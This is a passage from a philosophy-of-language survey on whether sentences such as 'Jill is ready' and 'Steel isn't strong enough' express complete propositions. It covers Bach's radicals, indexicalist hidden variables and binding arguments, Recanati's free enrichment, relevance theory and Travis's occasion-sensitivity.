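One could also keep the schema but interpret it more weakly. In a doctoral thesis, Kimberley argues that the truth conditions in a semantic theory need not specify a determinate way for the world to be, and that they serve to describe the structural limits a sentence places on what people can say with it. Bach could accept the schema on this reading, but it would no longer support thin propositions.

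Bach dismisses the advice to ask a metaphysician what being simply ready consists in, comparing it to a priest sending someone curious about holy water to a chemist. He adds that the metaphysician might report that "ready" expresses a function rather than a property, and that the function yields a property only when given something to be ready for. Cappelen and Lepore would then have to agree that "Art is ready" expresses no proposition.

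### Does incompleteness spread?

Cappelen and Lepore's strongest objection is that if "ready" and "enough" leave a gap, so does nearly every sentence. If "Steel isn't strong enough" has no truth condition because it leaves open what steel isn't strong enough for, then "Steel isn't strong enough to support the roof" should have none either, because it also leaves questions open. Cappelen and Lepore ask whether the steel must support the roof for a few seconds or three days, whether it matters if steel fails at temperatures over 390°, and how much steel is meant, since a tenth of a square inch won't hold up a roof. A longer sentence could answer these questions, but it would raise new ones, and they see no principled place to stop.

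In their book they say the same about "John went to the gym", in a passage Bach quotes. They ask whether he walked to the vicinity or did something inside, for how long, and what if he was sleepwalking. Travis would readily accept that no sentence is true or false by virtue of its meaning alone. Bach can't, because expansion has to start from a proposition, and if every sentence expressed only a propositional radical, there would be nothing to expand.

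Bach replies that people can always ask for more detail, which shows only that speakers often mean more than their sentences express. A question shows that a sentence is incomplete only if the sentence expresses no proposition until someone answers the question. "John went to the gym" can be true whatever John did there. If the speaker means that he went there to work out, Bach calls this expansion. But "John is ready" expresses nothing true or false until "Ready for what?" has an answer.

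This is the right kind of reply, but it doesn't explain how to recognise the questions that need answers. Bach says that a sentence is incomplete because it fails to express a proposition, and he admits that this is as unhelpful as Cappelen and Lepore's remark that "John is ready" expresses the proposition that John is ready. He grants that it is often hard to tell which sentences are complete, and he offers no general criterion. So his principle can't settle a disputed case, since we can apply it only if we already know whether the sentence expresses a proposition.

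What he does have is the question he asked about "hungry": could a speaker mean just this and no more? It works well for the gym. Someone asked where John is can answer that he went to the gym, and have no opinion about how he got there. She can't call him ready with nothing at all in mind. (A messenger might pass on the words "John is ready" without knowing what they were about, but she would presumably mean that he was ready for whatever it was.)

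The question helps less with "tall". Ball points out that a speaker who says "He is tall", meaning tall for a twelve-year-old boy, is completing the content if nobody can be just tall and expanding it if somebody can. Minimalists and their opponents disagree about whether anybody can be just tall. Bach also counts many more sentences as incomplete than the examples with "ready" suggest, including "That lamp is cheap", "Gentlemen prefer blondes" and "Even cowgirls sing the blues", so the lack of a criterion matters more.

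But the argument from spreading requires that there be no distinction between complete and incomplete sentences, and unclear cases don't show that. Cappelen and Lepore suppose that many people find the charge of incompleteness more powerful against some sentences than against others, though they think such reactions have no bearing on truth conditions. They also argue that if some utterances are true even though none answers every possible question, then a sentence can leave questions open and still have a truth condition. Bach agrees, and says so about the gym. But it doesn't follow that a sentence can have a truth condition no matter which questions it leaves open.

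The published exchange did not get much further. Cappelen and Lepore answered Bach in the same journal, in *Reply to Kent Bach, John Hawthorn, Kepa Korta & John Perry* (2007). They disclaimed Propositionalism, as they recall in *Kent Bach on Minimalism for Dummies*, and argued that Bach had not answered their central criticism. Bach replied in *Minimalism for dummies* that they had not addressed his own criticism and were exaggerating the force of their slippery slope argument. In a second rejoinder, *From the strange to the bizarre*, he suggested that they might welcome a minimalism without thin propositions.

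Cappelen and Lepore allow that some grammatical sentences may express no proposition, so refuting contextualism doesn't establish that "Art is ready" expresses one. They need a direct argument for that, and the truth schema doesn't provide it.

### "Not", "if" and "said that"

Bare sentences also occur inside longer ones. On the usual account, "not" turns a true sentence into a false one and vice versa. Bach holds that "Art is ready" is neither true nor false, so he has to explain what "not" operates on in "Art is not ready".

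Bach doesn't spell out an answer, but his picture of content suggests that "not" combines with the radical to make a larger radical with the same gap. Let R be the function he imagines the metaphysician discovering, which takes each thing x to the proposition that Art is ready for x. The content of "Art is not ready" is then the function that takes each x to ¬R(x), the negation of that proposition. The usual rule for "not" applies to every proposition R yields, and a speaker talking about the exam means ¬R(the exam).

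Bach's view avoids the trouble that Borg's unpronounced "something" causes under negation. An engineer who says that steel is not strong enough means that it is not strong enough for the cable. Her sentence contains no "something" for the negation to interact with, so Bach does not have to explain why its literal content is false.

Conditionals are a harder case because the speaker has to complete a clause that she doesn't assert. Someone who says "If Art is ready, we can eat" means the whole conditional and only supposes that Art is ready for dinner. Bach can allow this, because an impliciture is built from the parts of a sentence's content, but completion then has to work clause by clause. Bach adds that some conditionals are incomplete for a different reason. One speaker can truly say "If Lincoln hadn't gone to the theater, he wouldn't have been assassinated", and another can truly say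 that he would have been assassinated anyway, if the two hold different background facts fixed.

Bach holds that "Nina said that John is ready" is strictly accurate, even though the words after "that" express only a radical. He relies on J. L. Austin's distinction between a locutionary act, which is uttering words with a certain sense and reference, and an illocutionary act, such as stating. Nina can say a radical in the locutionary sense, but a report of what she asserted has to specify what John is ready for, such as the exam or the rain. Cappelen and Lepore use "said that" reports to test for context-sensitivity, and Bach objects that they assume the embedded content is a proposition.

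"Believes" can't work like "said", because for Bach a radical is never the content of a thought. "Mary believes that John is ready" must therefore be incomplete itself, while "Nina said that John is ready" is complete. The two sentences have the same syntax, so Bach has to attribute the difference to the meanings of "say" and "believe".

The function R has a place for what Art is ready for, but Bach denies that the sentence "Art is ready" has one. He says that anyone who thinks it does must give a syntactic argument, which must also explain why "Al has finished" is grammatical without an object but "Al has completed" is not.

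## Indexicalism and the slot that context fills

Bach asked for a syntactic argument, and indexicalists believe they have one. They hold that "Art is ready" contains an unpronounced place for what Art is ready for, and that the sentence is true or false only once context fills that place.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains an indexical, such as "you", as an expression with a single conventional meaning and a content that varies with the context. Stokke (2008) notes in *Interpretation and Indexicality* that the term, on its most inclusive use, covers "strong" in "steel isn't strong enough", along with "local" and "every bottle". Applying the term this broadly doesn't explain how the context-sensitivity gets into the sentence, and indexicalists disagree about this.

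### Where the slot might be

Jason Stanley holds that the slot is part of the sentence's syntax. He begins *Semantics in Context* with the sentence "Some philosophers are from New York". English speakers know what would make it true, and the obvious explanation is that they know the words and how to combine them. This explanation seems to fail when someone says "He is tall" about a seven-year-old who is five feet tall, because no word in the sentence means "for a seven-year-old". Stanley sees three ways to defend the explanation against such examples: the supposed reading may not belong to the truth conditions, a visible word may have a more complicated meaning than people assumed, or the sentence may contain unpronounced structure.

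His sample of troublesome sentences includes "John is finished", meaning finished with grading, which is a near relative of "John is ready". If "ready" comes with unpronounced structure, "Jill is ready" has the form

Jill is ready *e*

where *e* is a variable, in effect a silent pronoun. The entry for the word makes it a relation between a person and an activity or event:

"ready" is true of a person x and an activity or event e if and only if x is prepared for e.

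The speaker's intentions determine the value of *e*, just as they determine the referent of "she", and the entry for "ready" limits what that value can be. When a tutor is talking about the exam, *e* is the exam, and the sentence is true if and only if Jill is prepared for it. Borg also gives "ready" a second place, but in her account "something" always fills it.

Rothschild and Segal, in *Indexical Predicates*, do without the variable. Their main example is a watermelon with green skin and red flesh. A greengrocer whose customer wants a red watermelon points to it and says "It's red". A painter working on a still life has the same melon on his desk beside a red apple, and he says of the melon "It's not red". Both seem to speak truly. Rothschild and Segal conclude that "red" is itself an indexical, and that the set of things it applies to changes from one conversation to the next. They number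 the conversations and attach the number to the word, so that "red" in conversation j applies to whatever is red by the standards of j. They don't discuss "ready", but the same recipe gives this entry:

x satisfies "ready" in conversation j if and only if x counts as ready by the standards of conversation j.

This entry has no slot for the exam, which matters only because it helps to set the standards. This is close to MacFarlane's view, except that on his view Nina expresses the same proposition in both scenes. Rothschild and Segal think that how hearers work out the standards is an important question, but not one for semantics.

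Kenneth Taylor, in *Sex, Breakfast, and Descriptus Interruptus* (2001), puts the slot in the verb's dictionary entry. In his best-known example, "It's raining", the entry for "rain" has an argument place for a location, which context must fill even though nothing in the sentence's syntax stands for a location. Dancing always happens somewhere too, but the entry for "dance" has no such place. This is a useful answer to Cappelen and Lepore's comparison of "ready" with "dances", because it treats the difference as a fact about the words and doesn't require settling what readiness is. Condoravdi and Gawron find implicit arguments of this general kind in "win", "local" and "imminent".

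Stanley thinks it matters whether hidden variables belong to a sentence's syntax or to a word's dictionary entry. He used to attach the variables in phrases like "every bottle" to the same point in the sentence's structure as the noun. He gave this up partly because it suggested that the variables were only part of the noun's lexical structure, and he takes his evidence to show that they are part of the syntax.

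In *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents*, Cappelen and Lepore reject Taylor's account of rain. They hold that "It's raining" expresses a location-neutral proposition, and that hearers look for a location only because where it rains determines who gets wet and which roads become slippery. One could explain "ready" the same way, since people usually care what somebody is ready for, but the explanation is easier to believe about rain. Rain that falls somewhere or other is still rain, while it is hard to say what the activity-neutral fact about Jill would be.

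### "Strong enough" with numbers

"Enough" connects an adjective to a purpose:

"x is Adj enough for p" is true if and only if the degree to which x is Adj is at least the minimum that p requires.

Cécile Meier, in *The Meaning of Too, Enough, and So ... That* (2003), uses a conditional to explain what a purpose requires. Roughly, Bertha is old enough to drive a car if her age is at least the lowest age at which, if she were that old, she would be allowed to drive one. For steel, the condition concerns what is physically possible instead of what is allowed. Writing s for steel's actual strength, "steel is strong enough for p" is true if and only if

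s ≥ min{d : if steel had strength d, it could serve p}.

Valentine Hacquard, in *Aspects of Too and Enough Constructions* (2005), describes how tense and aspect can change what an "enough" sentence implies. With certain past-tense forms in French, the equivalent of "Jean was quick enough to escape" implies that he did escape. This complication doesn't arise for a present-tense sentence about steel.

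In the bare sentence, the purpose p is unpronounced and context has to supply it. Suppose steel can withstand a stress of 500 megapascals. One purpose is a beam in a garage roof, which has to withstand 150 megapascals. The other is a steel cable 300 kilometres long, hanging under its own weight. The stress at the top of the cable is roughly its density times gravity times its length, or 7,850 × 9.8 × 300,000, which is about 23,000 megapascals.

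| Value of p | Steel's strength | Minimum for p | "Steel is strong enough" | "Steel is not strong enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the garage roof | 500 | 150 | true | false |
| the cable | 500 | 23,000 | false | true |

Steel is equally strong in both rows, and only the purpose differs. The engineer is right to say that steel is not strong enough when the job under discussion is the cable, but the builder is wrong to say it when the job is the roof. Borg's unpronounced "something" would give both utterances the same truth value, whichever scope "not" has.

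The entry also explains why "strong enough" needs no comparison class, although "strong" on its own seems to need one. The purpose sets the threshold, so a child can be tall enough for a roller coaster without being tall.

Indexicalists have a better answer than Bach to the charge that incompleteness spreads. Cappelen and Lepore asked how long the steel must support the roof and at what temperature. An indexicalist can say that "enough" has a slot for a purpose but none for a temperature. If the speaker's purpose is a roof that will survive a fire, the required minimum goes up, but the sentence is complete once context supplies that purpose. On this view, a sentence is complete when every slot has a value. Bach offered no such general criterion, though this one is only as reliable as the methods for finding slots.

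### When the completion varies within one sentence

The best-known method is the binding argument. Suppose Jill sat a French exam in May and a law exam in June, and someone says:

Whenever there was an exam, Jill was ready.

The speaker means that Jill was ready for French in May and for law in June, so no single exam can be the value of *e*. If *e* were the French exam, the sentence would mean that Jill was ready for French in June too. But a variable doesn't need a single value if a quantifier binds it, as "every man" binds "his" in "Every man likes his mother". If "whenever there was an exam" binds *e*, the sentence means that for every exam *e*, Jill was ready for *e*. Binding is a relation between parts of a sentence, so "ready" must come with a part that "whenever there was an exam" can bind.

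Observations of this kind go back to Partee's *Binding Implicit Variables in Quantified Contexts* (1989), which discusses words such as "local" and "enemy". "Every man faced an enemy" can mean that each man faced an enemy of his own. Partee concluded that language doesn't always represent binding. Stanley uses the same kind of evidence to argue the opposite, that the syntax contains a variable.

Stanley has argued that bound readings always result from a syntactic process and, more cautiously, that a hidden variable best explains them. He denies making the argument his opponents often attribute to him, that the quantifier would be ungrammatical if it had nothing to bind. Objecting to hidden variables is not enough to answer the more cautious argument, because a critic also has to explain the bound readings in some other way.

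"Ready" could work without a variable if, in a conversation about exams, it just means prepared for whatever exam one faces at the time, such as French in May and law in June. Stanley considers a similar proposal about "old", using the sentence "Every sports team has a member who is old". In the example, Bob belongs to a gymnastics team, a chess club and a baseball team. He is old for a gymnast but not for a chess player or a baseball player, and nobody else on the three teams is old for their sport. The sentence seems false, but it would be true if "old" meant old for some sport one plays, because Bob is on every team and is old for a gymnast.

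The same problem arises with "ready". The French and law exams both begin at nine, and Jill is due to sit both but has prepared only for French. It seems true that only one exam, law, began before Jill was ready. If "ready" meant prepared for some exam she faced, she was ready at nine, and neither exam began before she was ready. If it meant prepared for every exam she faced, she wasn't ready at nine, and both did. For the sentence to be true, "ready" has to mean prepared for French when applied to the French exam and prepared for law when applied to the law exam.

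Rothschild and Segal concede that a plain indexical can't produce bound readings. They defend their account of "red" by arguing that the evidence for bound readings is much weaker for "red" than for "enemy". In this respect "ready" is like "enemy". To account for bound readings of "tall", they suggest that a predicate may apply to a person under a description. In their example, Bill Clinton the president was great but Bill Clinton the husband wasn't. So perhaps Jill the French candidate was ready at nine and Jill the law candidate wasn't. But the theory then needs a separate description of Jill for each exam, and a variable for the exam would be simpler.

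They also have a fair objection to relying on sentences with "whenever". A modifier like "in many places" may itself introduce the slot it binds, so "The field is brown in many places" doesn't show that "brown" always has a slot for places. "Whenever there was an exam" is also a modifier, so it doesn't show that the bare sentence "Jill was ready" has a slot. The sentence about the timetable clash is better evidence, because its quantifier, "only one exam", is the subject.

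Peter Pagin tries to explain bound readings by treating "every time" and similar phrases as quantifiers over contexts. "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains" would then mean that "if John lights a cigarette, it rains" is true in every context that differs from the present one at most in its time and place. Stanley replies with "Whenever wind blows through a mountain pass, it starts to rain". If wind blew through an empty pass and no rain followed, the sentence would be false, but a context must include a speaker, so Pagin's account would ignore that pass.

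Another approach, variable-free semantics, is more relevant to the dispute with Bach. In Pauline Jacobson's version, the syntax has no variables, and the meanings of words change type instead. Stanley sets the approach aside because, like his own view, it makes bound readings a matter of semantics. But he notes that a sentence with an unfilled place then expresses a function to propositions, and that supplying the missing item is closer to Bach's completion than to free enrichment. Applied to "Jill is ready", this gives a function from activities to propositions, like the R in the last section. So the bound readings are good evidence that the meaning of "ready" has an open place that other parts of the sentence can operate on. They don't settle whether context fills that place in the bare sentence or only the speaker does.

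### Too many variables?

Critics object that the binding argument would put variables everywhere. Cappelen and Lepore imagine Sally, a confused mathematical anthropologist who wants to know whether mathematical truths are universal. She reports, "Everywhere I go, 2 + 2 = 4." By the reasoning above, "2 + 2 = 4" should contain a hidden variable for places, which is absurd. Stanley replies that the sentence is grammatical but lacks the bound reading. Nobody knows what it would be for a sum to be true at a place, and Sally's confusion doesn't give her sentence that meaning, so the example refutes only the version of the argument that Stanley disowns.

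Recanati's example, "John is anorexic, but whenever his father cooks mushrooms, he eats", is harder to dismiss. A hearer understands that John eats the mushrooms, so what he eats seems to vary with what his father cooks. Yet Recanati thinks "he eats" contains no hidden variable for food.

Stanley answers with a test from Luisa Martí. Suppose the claim is that whenever John's father cooks mushrooms, John eats. Someone who knows that John eats broccoli on those occasions can't object, "No he doesn't, he eats broccoli." The claim is true if John eats anything at all, and a hearer who takes it to mean that he eats the mushrooms is relying on what she knows about family meals. But if the claim is that whenever John lights a cigarette, it rains, then "No it doesn't, though it rains somewhere else" is a good objection, because the claim is true only if it rains in the right place.

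"Ready" behaves like "rain" on this test. If someone says that Jill was ready whenever there was an exam, a classmate can object, "No she wasn't, she was only ever ready for the party afterwards." The test also works without the "whenever" clause. If a tutor says that Jill is ready, meaning for the law exam, a colleague can reply, "No she isn't, she's ready for French." This suggests that the completion is part of what hearers assess as true or false. Bach can accept that, because he thinks hearers assess what the speaker means.

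Richard Breheny also worries that one hidden item may depend on several others. His example is "Every paranoid artist thinks no dealer will stop at selling every forged painting". Breheny takes "every forged painting" to mean every forgery of the artist's own work that comes into the dealer's possession, so which forgeries count depends on both the artist and the dealer. Stanley gives each noun a pair of variables, one for a function and one for its input, so which forgeries count can depend only on the dealer. Stanley reports that none of his informants got Breheny's reading.

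Double dependence is easier to hear with "ready". Suppose each coach has picked a different race for each runner, and every coach told every runner that she was ready. The race varies with both the coach and the runner, so a function with one input isn't enough. An indexicalist can allow functions with more inputs, but must then say whether the extra variables are also present in "Jill is ready", where they would serve no purpose.

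Hidden variables also don't behave quite like pronouns. Cappelen and Lepore point out that nobody can follow "Tigers are mammals" with "and it is a big domain", using "it" to refer to the hidden domain of tigers. Stanley replies that this test would also rule out a hidden argument in "enemy", where one is very plausible. When Bill says "John talked to an enemy", meaning an enemy of Bill's, nobody can follow with "He has many enemies", using "he" to pick up the hidden reference to Bill. Partee, however, would not have put that argument in the syntax either.

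### Omissions the hearer must be able to identify

The contrast between eating and readiness also shows up in grammar. Charles Fillmore's *Pragmatically Controlled Zero Anaphora* (1986) distinguishes two ways of leaving out a verb's object. The omitted object of "eat" is indefinite, and neither speaker nor hearer needs to know what it was. The omitted object of "find out" is definite, and the speaker expects the hearer to be able to identify it. Adding "I wonder what" shows the difference. "She ate, I wonder what" is fine, but "She found out, I wonder what" is odd because the speaker seems not to know what they have just claimed.

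"She is ready, I wonder for what" is odd in the same way. So the omission in "ready" is definite. (The oddness disappears in "She said she was ready, I wonder for what", where the speaker is only passing on somebody else's claim.)

This counts against Borg's lexical entry for "ready", which predicts that a speaker can call Jill ready and then wonder what she is ready for, just as a speaker can say that Jill ate and wonder what she ate. If Borg replies that speakers need not mean the literal content, she has to explain why they so easily use "she ate" to convey only that the person ate something. The test doesn't favor indexicalism over Bach's view, which predicts the same oddness.

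"Enough" behaves like "ready". "Steel isn't strong enough, I wonder for what" sounds just as confused. This can be hard to notice because "enough" often comes with an ordinary purpose that everybody knows. Someone who looks in the fridge and says that there is enough milk may not have thought about what it is for, but she still means enough for the household's usual needs, and her hearer can tell. The denial test gives the same result. If someone says "Steel is strong enough" about the cable, one can object that it is strong enough only for a roof.

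Research on omitted objects also bears on Bach's contrast between "finished" and "completed". "Eat" and "devour" differ in the same way, since one can say "she ate" but not "she devoured". Chaves, Kay and Michaelis (2025), in *Unrealized Arguments and the Grammar of Context*, argue that neither a verb's meaning nor the prominence of its arguments in the conversation accurately predicts which arguments speakers may omit. On their account, individual words permit some omissions and grammatical constructions permit others. An indexicalist can therefore say that "finish" allows its second argument to go unpronounced and "complete" doesn't. This describes the difference more than it explains it, and doesn't show that the missing argument is in the syntax, but linguists need some such description whether or not they believe in hidden variables. Iten, Junker and colleagues (2005), in *Null Complements*,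 ask whether omissions in sentences such as "I applied" and "Samir found out at midnight" are permitted by syntax or by meaning and use.

### Indexicals that nobody noticed

Lenny Clapp, in *Three Challenges for Indexicalism* (2012), describes indexicalism as the view that there are unobvious indexicals as well as obvious ones, and argues that it faces obstacles its defenders have yet to overcome. It is odd that no one noticed sooner that such common words were indexicals. Travis, Zoltán Szabó and Stephen Neale have each doubted that the new candidates resemble "I" and "now" closely enough to count as indexicals. Rothschild and Segal reply to all three, defending the view that "red" is an indexical.

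Travis says that pointing to some feature of the situation seems to be part of what "I" and "now" mean, but not part of what "green" means. Rothschild and Segal parody this argument by saying that expressing generality seems to be part of what "all" means, but not part of what "the" means, and yet many semanticists treat "the" as a quantifier. They think first impressions of this kind are no real evidence against a theory with independent support. Speakers also use "any" and "ever" correctly without being conscious of the property that governs where they can use them.

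Szabó expects the dictionary entry of an indexical to tell people how to find its content, as the entry for "I" does. Rothschild and Segal reply that the rule for "that" is hardly informative. The word picks out whatever the speaker demonstrates, and there are countless ways to demonstrate something. Neale thinks indexicals are essentially perspectival, in that they describe things from the standpoint of the speech act. The reply is that "he" and "it" don't seem to do this, although their reference obviously varies.

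These doubts are more troubling for "red" than for "ready". English speakers need an example like the watermelon to notice that "red" might leave something open, but they ask "ready for what?" unprompted, and a phrase with "for" answers the question. "Enough" is similar to "ready" in this respect. Speakers already recognize that these two words leave something open. The indexicalist adds that a silent item represents it even when nobody uses the "for" phrase, and she still relies mainly on the binding argument to support that claim.

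## Free enrichment and occasion-sensitivity

Indexicalists hold that context changes what a sentence expresses only by filling a slot in it. François Recanati thinks context does more. In *Literal Meaning*, he discusses a speaker who turns down food by saying "I've had breakfast". Taken strictly, her sentence is true even if she has had breakfast only once, twenty years ago. She obviously means that she has had it today, but no word in the sentence stands for "today", and the sentence seems to express a complete proposition without it.

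Recanati calls the filling of slots in a sentence's meaning saturation. It is mandatory, because "He is tall" expresses no complete proposition until "he" refers to somebody. Free enrichment adds material that no word or slot calls for, as when "I've had breakfast" is understood to mean that the speaker has had breakfast today. It is optional, because the sentence would express a proposition without it. On Recanati's view, called truth-conditional pragmatics, both processes contribute to what is said, whereas a minimalist would count "today" as something the speaker merely conveys.

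Context must complete "Jill is ready" by supplying what Jill is ready for, such as an exam. Zouhar (2011), in *What is Wrong with Unarticulated Constituents?*, uses "Jane is ready" to explain what Recanati means by saturation, because Jane has to be ready for something. Recanati doesn't need a silent variable in the syntax to explain this. He thinks it is enough that a word denotes a two-place relation, as "notice" arguably does, since hearers who understand the word will then look for the second item. So he can agree with Stanley that the completion is mandatory. They disagree about whether context can add anything more once every slot is filled.

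### Telling the optional from the mandatory

Recanati tests whether an addition is optional by looking for a context in which the sentence is true or false without it. He uses this test to argue that "It's raining" has no slot for a place. In his example, rain has become extremely rare, and detectors all over the territory ring a single bell when one of them gets wet. After weeks of drought the bell rings, and the weatherman in the next room shouts "It's raining!" before he has seen which detector set it off. What he says is true if it is raining somewhere or other.

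We can apply the same test to "ready". Suppose a bell rings whenever Jill, who is disorganised, becomes ready for anything. After weeks of silence it rings, and her brother shouts "Jill is ready!" It is hard to hear this as true just because there is something she is ready for. He would have to shout "Jill is ready for something!" The test therefore separates "ready" from "rain". This result suits Recanati better than Borg, who thinks that "Jill is ready" literally means that Jill is ready for something.

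A second test, which Zouhar also takes from Recanati, resembles Fillmore's "I wonder what" test. A speaker who says that John has danced can sensibly answer "Where?" with "I have no idea", but a speaker who says that he has arrived can't, so "arrive" has a slot for a place.

Recanati uses what he calls a variadic function to explain how an addition that counts as optional enters the proposition. Such a function turns one relation into another with more or fewer places. Suppose a tutor says "Jill is ready for the exam" and means that she could sit it without notes. Saturation gives a two-place relation, R(Jill, the exam). The function turns R into R′, which has a third place for a manner, and the context also supplies the manner, giving R′(Jill, the exam, without notes).

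Zouhar thinks free enrichment is unnecessary because the predicates already have the places needed. In "Jane took out her key and opened the door", "opened" can be a three-place predicate with room for the way she opened it, and the context fills that place with the key. He denies that the tests show otherwise, since he thinks a speaker can use a sentence with such a predicate and still have no idea how Jane opened the door. His account gets rid of free enrichment, but only by giving words places for whatever speakers happen to add. If "opened" has a place for a key, indexicalists can hardly answer the charge that incompleteness spreads, as they did before, by insisting that "enough" has no place for a temperature.

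### The availability requirement

Recanati (1989), in *The Pragmatics of What is Said*, uses the Availability Principle to argue that "today" is part of what the speaker says, and not just part of what she gets across. According to this principle, theorists deciding whether a contextual element belongs to what is said should try to preserve people's ordinary intuitions about the matter. The principle rests on the psychological hypothesis that what is said is open to a speaker's conscious awareness, while the abstract meaning of the sentence isn't.

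Recanati argues that if a speaker who turns down food with "I've had breakfast" says only that she has had breakfast at least once in her life, then she doesn't know what she is saying and would be astonished to be told. The same goes for someone who says "Everybody went to Paris" about the staff of Johnson and Johnson. Recanati denies that this speaker is talking non-literally, as she would be if she told a friend "You are the cream in my coffee". A person who says that knows her words say something absurd, whereas the person talking about Paris has no idea that she has said anything about every human being.

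The principle makes trouble for the thin proposition. Nina, asked in the hallway what she has just said about John, would answer that he is ready for the rain. She wouldn't say that he is just ready, or ready for something. Cappelen and Lepore are more exposed here than Borg, because they hold that Nina asserts the thin proposition along with everything else. Borg doesn't claim that speakers mean it or are aware of it, so she can let Recanati have the phrase "what is said" and keep semantic content for herself. (Cappelen and Lepore turn the complaint around. In *A Tall Tale*, Cappelen and Lepore argue that it is Recanati's notion of communicated content that fails tests for psychological reality.)

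But the principle doesn't establish free enrichment, because an indexicalist also holds that Nina says John is ready for the rain. In 1989 Recanati himself left open whether "I've had breakfast" needs free enrichment or has a slot for a stretch of time, and he thought the slot had an advantage when the sentence is negative. At the time, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson treated the addition of "today" as a strengthening, which replaces a proposition with one that entails it. This gives "I have had breakfast" its usual meaning but not "I have not had breakfast", because not having had breakfast today doesn't entail never having had it. Recanati points out that this problem can be avoided by strengthening "I have had breakfast" first and then negating the result. "Steel is not strong enough" needs the same order. The engineer's claim about the cable doesn't entail that steel is too weak for everything,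 so "for the cable" has to be added before "not" applies.

Recanati's theory also addresses a difficulty that came up for Bach, which was how a hearer can reason from something neither true nor false. *Literal Meaning* separates primary processes, such as saturation and free enrichment, from the secondary ones that produce implicatures. *Primary pragmatic processes* (Recanati 2003) explains that only the secondary processes start from a proposition. To work out that Amelia doesn't want cake, a hearer needs the premise that she has said she is on a diet. The hearer needs no such premise to work out that John is ready for the rain, because for Recanati the hearer just takes the most accessible candidate interpretation, without reasoning from what Nina said.

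### From "Jill is ready" to an explicature

Relevance theory, Sperber and Wilson's account of communication, explains in more detail how the hearer arrives at a complete proposition. As Borg and Fisher explain it, the basic idea is that an utterance changes what a hearer believes, and that the changes should be worth the effort of understanding it. The words and grammar usually provide only an incomplete logical form. The hearer completes it by resolving ambiguities, fixing what the referring expressions refer to and enriching the result. Relevance theorists call the resulting proposition the explicature.

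Suppose two invigilators are waiting outside an exam hall. One asks whether they can start, and the other looks through the door and says "Jill is ready". From the words alone, the hearer learns only that someone called Jill is now ready for something unspecified. He assumes Jill is the candidate who has been holding everyone up. He also expects an answer to his question, and "for the exam" is the first completion to come to mind. He knows that they were waiting only for Jill, so with this completion the remark implies that they can start. "Ready for lunch" would have taken more effort to reach and given him no information he wanted. He therefore accepts "for the exam" and doesn't look for another completion.

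Relevance theorists think hearers often work backwards from a conclusion they already expect, adjusting the explicature to fit it. Here the conclusion that the exam can start settles which kind of readiness the invigilator means. She means that Jill is in her seat with a pen, and is making no claim about how well Jill knows French. The hearer infers this detail, since no phrase with "for" supplies it.

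Relevance theorists use one kind of process for explicatures and implicatures alike, so they need another way to distinguish them. In the 1980s, the relevance theorist Robyn Carston proposed that an implicature must be independent of what the speaker says, and in particular that neither may entail the other. On Borg's account, "Jill is ready" expresses only the thin proposition that Jill is ready for something. "Jill is ready for the exam" entails that proposition, so by Carston's criterion it can't be an implicature, and the exam belongs in the explicature. Recanati agrees with most of Carston's results but rejects her criterion, and Borg argues in *Exploding Explicatures* that relevance theorists define the explicature in three ways that don't always agree.

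### Travis and "Sid grunts"

Suppose Jill has revised for weeks but is still in the corridor, looking for a pen. Her tutor tells her parents on the phone, "Jill is ready for the exam", while the invigilator at the door says, "Jill isn't ready for the exam". Both seem to be right, which is a problem for anyone who thinks "for the exam" completes the sentence "Jill is ready". An indexicalist can reply that the tutor means ready to pass the exam and the invigilator means ready to start it. But the same problem arises for "ready to start the exam", because someone who has a pen and a seat but is too nervous to read the first question is ready to start in one sense and not in another.

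Charles Travis thinks that this happens with every predicate. He argues for it in *Insensitive semantics* (2006), a critical notice that bears the same title as the book by Cappelen and Lepore that it discusses. His target is the truth schema, and he picks a sentence that nobody would call incomplete:

"Sid grunts" is true if and only if Sid grunts.

Being a grunter can be understood in different ways. On one understanding, Sid is a grunter if he habitually grunts, perhaps instead of answering people. On another, he is a grunter if he grunts when somebody punches him in the stomach, as most of us would. Travis asks how the theorist who writes down the schema is using its last word.

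If she is using "grunts" on one of these understandings, say the one about habits, she has stated the wrong condition and the schema is false. The English sentence "Sid grunts" isn't specifically about habits, and a speaker could use it, with the same meaning, about what Sid does when punched. If she is using "grunts" on no particular understanding, the schema is empty. Travis says that she hasn't stated a condition at all in this case, because being a grunter on no understanding of what that involves is "just not a way for Sid to be".

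Bach's objection to the schema concerned only incomplete sentences such as "Art is ready", but Travis's dilemma applies equally to sentences that Bach considers complete.

A minimalist will deny that the second option is empty. She uses "grunts" to mean grunts, and the different understandings are only different ways of being a grunter, as the tango and the foxtrot are different ways of dancing. Travis replies that this would require a way for things to be that can't itself be understood in different ways, and he doesn't believe there are any. The minimalist could also pick an answer to whether grunting when punched is enough. If it is, nearly everyone grunts, and the sentence is trivially true. If it isn't, a speaker who uses the sentence that way says something literally false. Either answer provides a truth condition, but it is hard to see what in English could make one of them correct.

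Conrad (2011), in *Linguistic Meaning and the Minimalism Contextualism Debate*, shows how radical contextualists get from "Jane is ready" to a claim about all predicates. If a red kettle is covered in black soot, someone who doesn't care how it came to be black will accept "The kettle is black", while someone who wants a kettle that is black underneath will reject it. The word "black" doesn't settle which part of the kettle has to be black, or how it must have become so, just as "ready" doesn't settle what Jane has to be ready for. As Conrad reconstructs the argument, the meaning of a word is only a very general instruction for applying it, and "ready", "black" and "round" are too general in the same way. On this view, "ready" is an ordinary predicate, and it attracts attention because the first thing it leaves open is easy to notice.

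Travis's argument doesn't prove that "ready" and "black" are alike in every way. It gives no reason to ignore the grammatical evidence that "ready" takes a "for" phrase and has bound readings. It is quite possible that "ready" has a slot and can still be understood in different ways once the slot is filled.

Travis is also not proposing a much longer list of indexicals, since an indexical has a rule or a range of values, and he thinks there is nothing of this kind to list. In a passage quoted in *What might be in the pure business of being true*, he denies that there is a right way to count the understandings of given words apart from the occasions on which people use them. Meaning still limits what a speaker can say. He allows that someone can truly call a squash ball round even as it flattens against the wall, but she can't say that it is on fire by calling it round.

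Travis holds that the right understanding on an occasion is the one reasonable judges would adopt. Borg and Fisher object that he then has to say who these judges are and which facts they respond to. His view also relies heavily on examples, the best known of which involves a Japanese maple with painted leaves. *Just what is it that makes Travis's examples so different, so appealing?* uses experimental studies of cases like his to raise worries about the informal way he presents them.

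### Does the sharpening ever stop?

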